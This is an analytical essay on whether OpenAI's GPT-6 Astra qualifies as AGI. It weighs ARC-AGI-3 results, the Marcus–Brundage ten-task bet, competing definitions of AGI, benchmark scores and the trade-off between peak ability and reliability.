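ARC Prize defines AGI as a system's ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. Astra kept track of objects and rules in a compact notation that it invented for each game. The entry "extend8 to3", for example, recorded a step in a plan.

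People still cost less than Astra. A human tester cost less than $18 a game, including the bonus. Astra's cheapest run would have had to cover nearly 1,000 games to match that price.

The foundation called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Few jobs are like that. A manager may have to decide which of two goals matters more while colleagues change their minds, and can't start over if the decision turns out badly.

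OpenAI's own results also show that progress was uneven. Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined score from many benchmarks. Sol had scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If Astra's general level of ability made it AGI, it is hard to see why the other two models were not AGI too. The case that AGI arrived with Astra depends on the abilities in which it made large advances, such as learning games, using a computer and finding security flaws.

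### Older tests and ten tasks

The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that popularised the term "AGI", published its comparison a week after the launch. It assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed since 1950, including Turing's imitation game, the coffee test and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. The society stressed that no test is generally accepted.

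The society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. There was no direct evaluation of Astra for several other abilities on the society's list. The society also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's remarks, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

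The society's list includes ten tasks from a bet that Gary Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only for someone who thinks the chance of success is above 91%. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

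| Task, in short | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | None in the launch results |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts | No test of the task; 4.2% on OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are small and simple |
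| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal software company with early access |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | No test at this standard; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | None in the launch results |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | None in the launch results |
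| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Helped improve two results about gaps between prime numbers |
| Turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check | Helped to do this for one famous proof; the bet requires 20 papers out of 20 |

On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a genuine advance but doubted that its success would carry over to open-ended tasks. He added, in a passage that *On Progress Toward AGI* reposts, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The table suggests that the fourth and tenth were the closest to being achieved. For most of the others, there was no result showing either success or failure.

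The bet has better rules than most tests of AGI. Judges whom both sides accept will decide the result. Each task may use up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, and one system, or a few, must do most of the tasks. But a system can miss only two of the ten, so it must succeed at one or more of the books, the screenplays and the Nobel-class discoveries, which almost no human could do. Failing would therefore not be strong evidence against AGI, though passing would be impressive evidence for it. Marcus and Brundage claimed only that a pass would count.

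### Whether anyone can test for AGI

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence in question is general. He told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched every human cognitive ability, and he is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction is more useful than Huang's statement because researchers can look for such things.

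Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", and what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked which humans, at which tasks, and with which tools. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. This is a reason to withhold judgement, and it applies equally to anyone who said that Astra was not AGI. The objection is a bigger problem for Brockman and Huang, because they made the claim and could have chosen a definition.

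In the 2025 position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue that the term makes people think they agree on a goal when they do not. They also argue that it encourages bad science, since nobody can design a sound experiment around such a vague target, and that it presents political choices about what to build as technical ones. They want researchers to name specific goals and to pursue several at once. The events of September 2026 fit the first complaint well, because Brockman, Huang, ARC Prize and Marcus all used "AGI" to mean different things.

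However, AGI can be defined more precisely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten broad cognitive abilities, all weighted equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both did especially badly at storing long-term memories. Someone else might choose other abilities or weights, as Goertzel pointed out about compound tests in 2011. But such a definition helps people who disagree about a model identify the ability in dispute. Marcus helped write it, so he has not refused to say what would satisfy him.

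Under some definitions, the whole dispute also depends on what a benchmark score measures. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus criticized earlier claims for confusing high scores with flexibility in the real world. Higher scores do not solve this problem, which had also affected BERT's comprehension score, because a system can do well on a task without having the ability the task is meant to test.

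### The case that the claim is right

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023, before Brockman, that AGI was already here. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were clumsy but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything that words can describe.

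This definition is faithful to the word "general", and a sceptic cannot answer it by listing things that a model does badly, since people do many things badly too. It is weak as a defence of the September claim because earlier models would also meet it, so Astra would not mark the arrival of AGI. The bar is also so low that a buyer or a government would learn very little from knowing that a model had reached it.

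In August 2025, thirteen months before the launch, the research company Forrester had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and other machines, and building its own tools. It expected a first, "competent" stage between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached this stage. Its best evidence for tool-building is that Astra wrote its own software libraries during games when it could run code.

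Forrester set its criteria in advance, which protects it from the charge of moving the goalposts that it makes against Marcus. But it also judged whether Astra met those criteria, and it judged generously. It found that Astra only just met the standard for learning, because what the model learns disappears at the end of a session, and it called collaboration "the thin leg". Its first stage also requires effective work only within a specific field under close supervision, which is an odd use of the word "general".

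Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His opinion is sceptical, but it partly supports the claim, because a machine that can do what Goertzel can do, but faster, is close to what most people mean by human-level ability. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power. That objection counts heavily under ARC Prize's definition, which includes efficiency, but not under a definition based only on what a system can do.

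The strongest case for the claim combines these points. Researchers had asked for a test that gives a system unfamiliar tasks its makers did not prepare it for. Goertzel had predicted that AGI programs would do very badly at such a test and then improve suddenly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, and the lower of Astra's two headline scores is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The same model does advanced mathematics, edits contracts and operates ordinary software. People in 1998 would probably have called it AGI without much argument.

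The main reply is that each of these successes took place within a single session. An employee who could learn a new game in minutes but remembered nothing the next morning would have a serious disability, and an employer would have to organise the work around it. Whether a system with this limitation has "roughly the full range" of human ability depends on how much weight one gives to memory and dependability. This disagreement is more specific than the one Brockman and Huang started.

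### Peak ability and reliability

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's scores on professional tasks were much further below the maximum than its scores on games. OpenAI reported 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. These were the highest scores on each benchmark in the company's launch table, but the table gives no human scores, so it does not show whether Astra outperforms people.

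Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and got mixed results, according to TNW's summary. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge benchmark was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and it did better than Sol at long pieces of knowledge work. It did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and on banking support and scientific programming. These kinds of work would count under the charter's definition.

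The length of task that Astra could handle alone shows how much depends on the reliability a user needs. Huxiu gives 12 hours if success half the time is enough, and 70 minutes if the user needs success 80% of the time. Suppose the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, so that

odds of success = (12 hours / length of task)^0.6.

This curve fits both figures and would put the limit for 95% reliability at about five minutes. That extrapolation could be well off, but it explains how one person can watch Astra finish a day's work while another finds that it cannot be left alone with a short job. Huxiu also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system had been running since before Astra's release. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

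A benchmark score also depends on how many tries the model gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% when given four. The higher figure measures peak ability, since a task counts as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds, so the first-attempt figure matters more to someone who has to rely on every attempt.

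The difference grows as models take on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 5 steps without a mistake 53% of the time (0.88^5) and 20 steps only 8% of the time (0.88^20). Agents can improve these odds by correcting some of their own errors, but then the user is relying on the agent to detect them.
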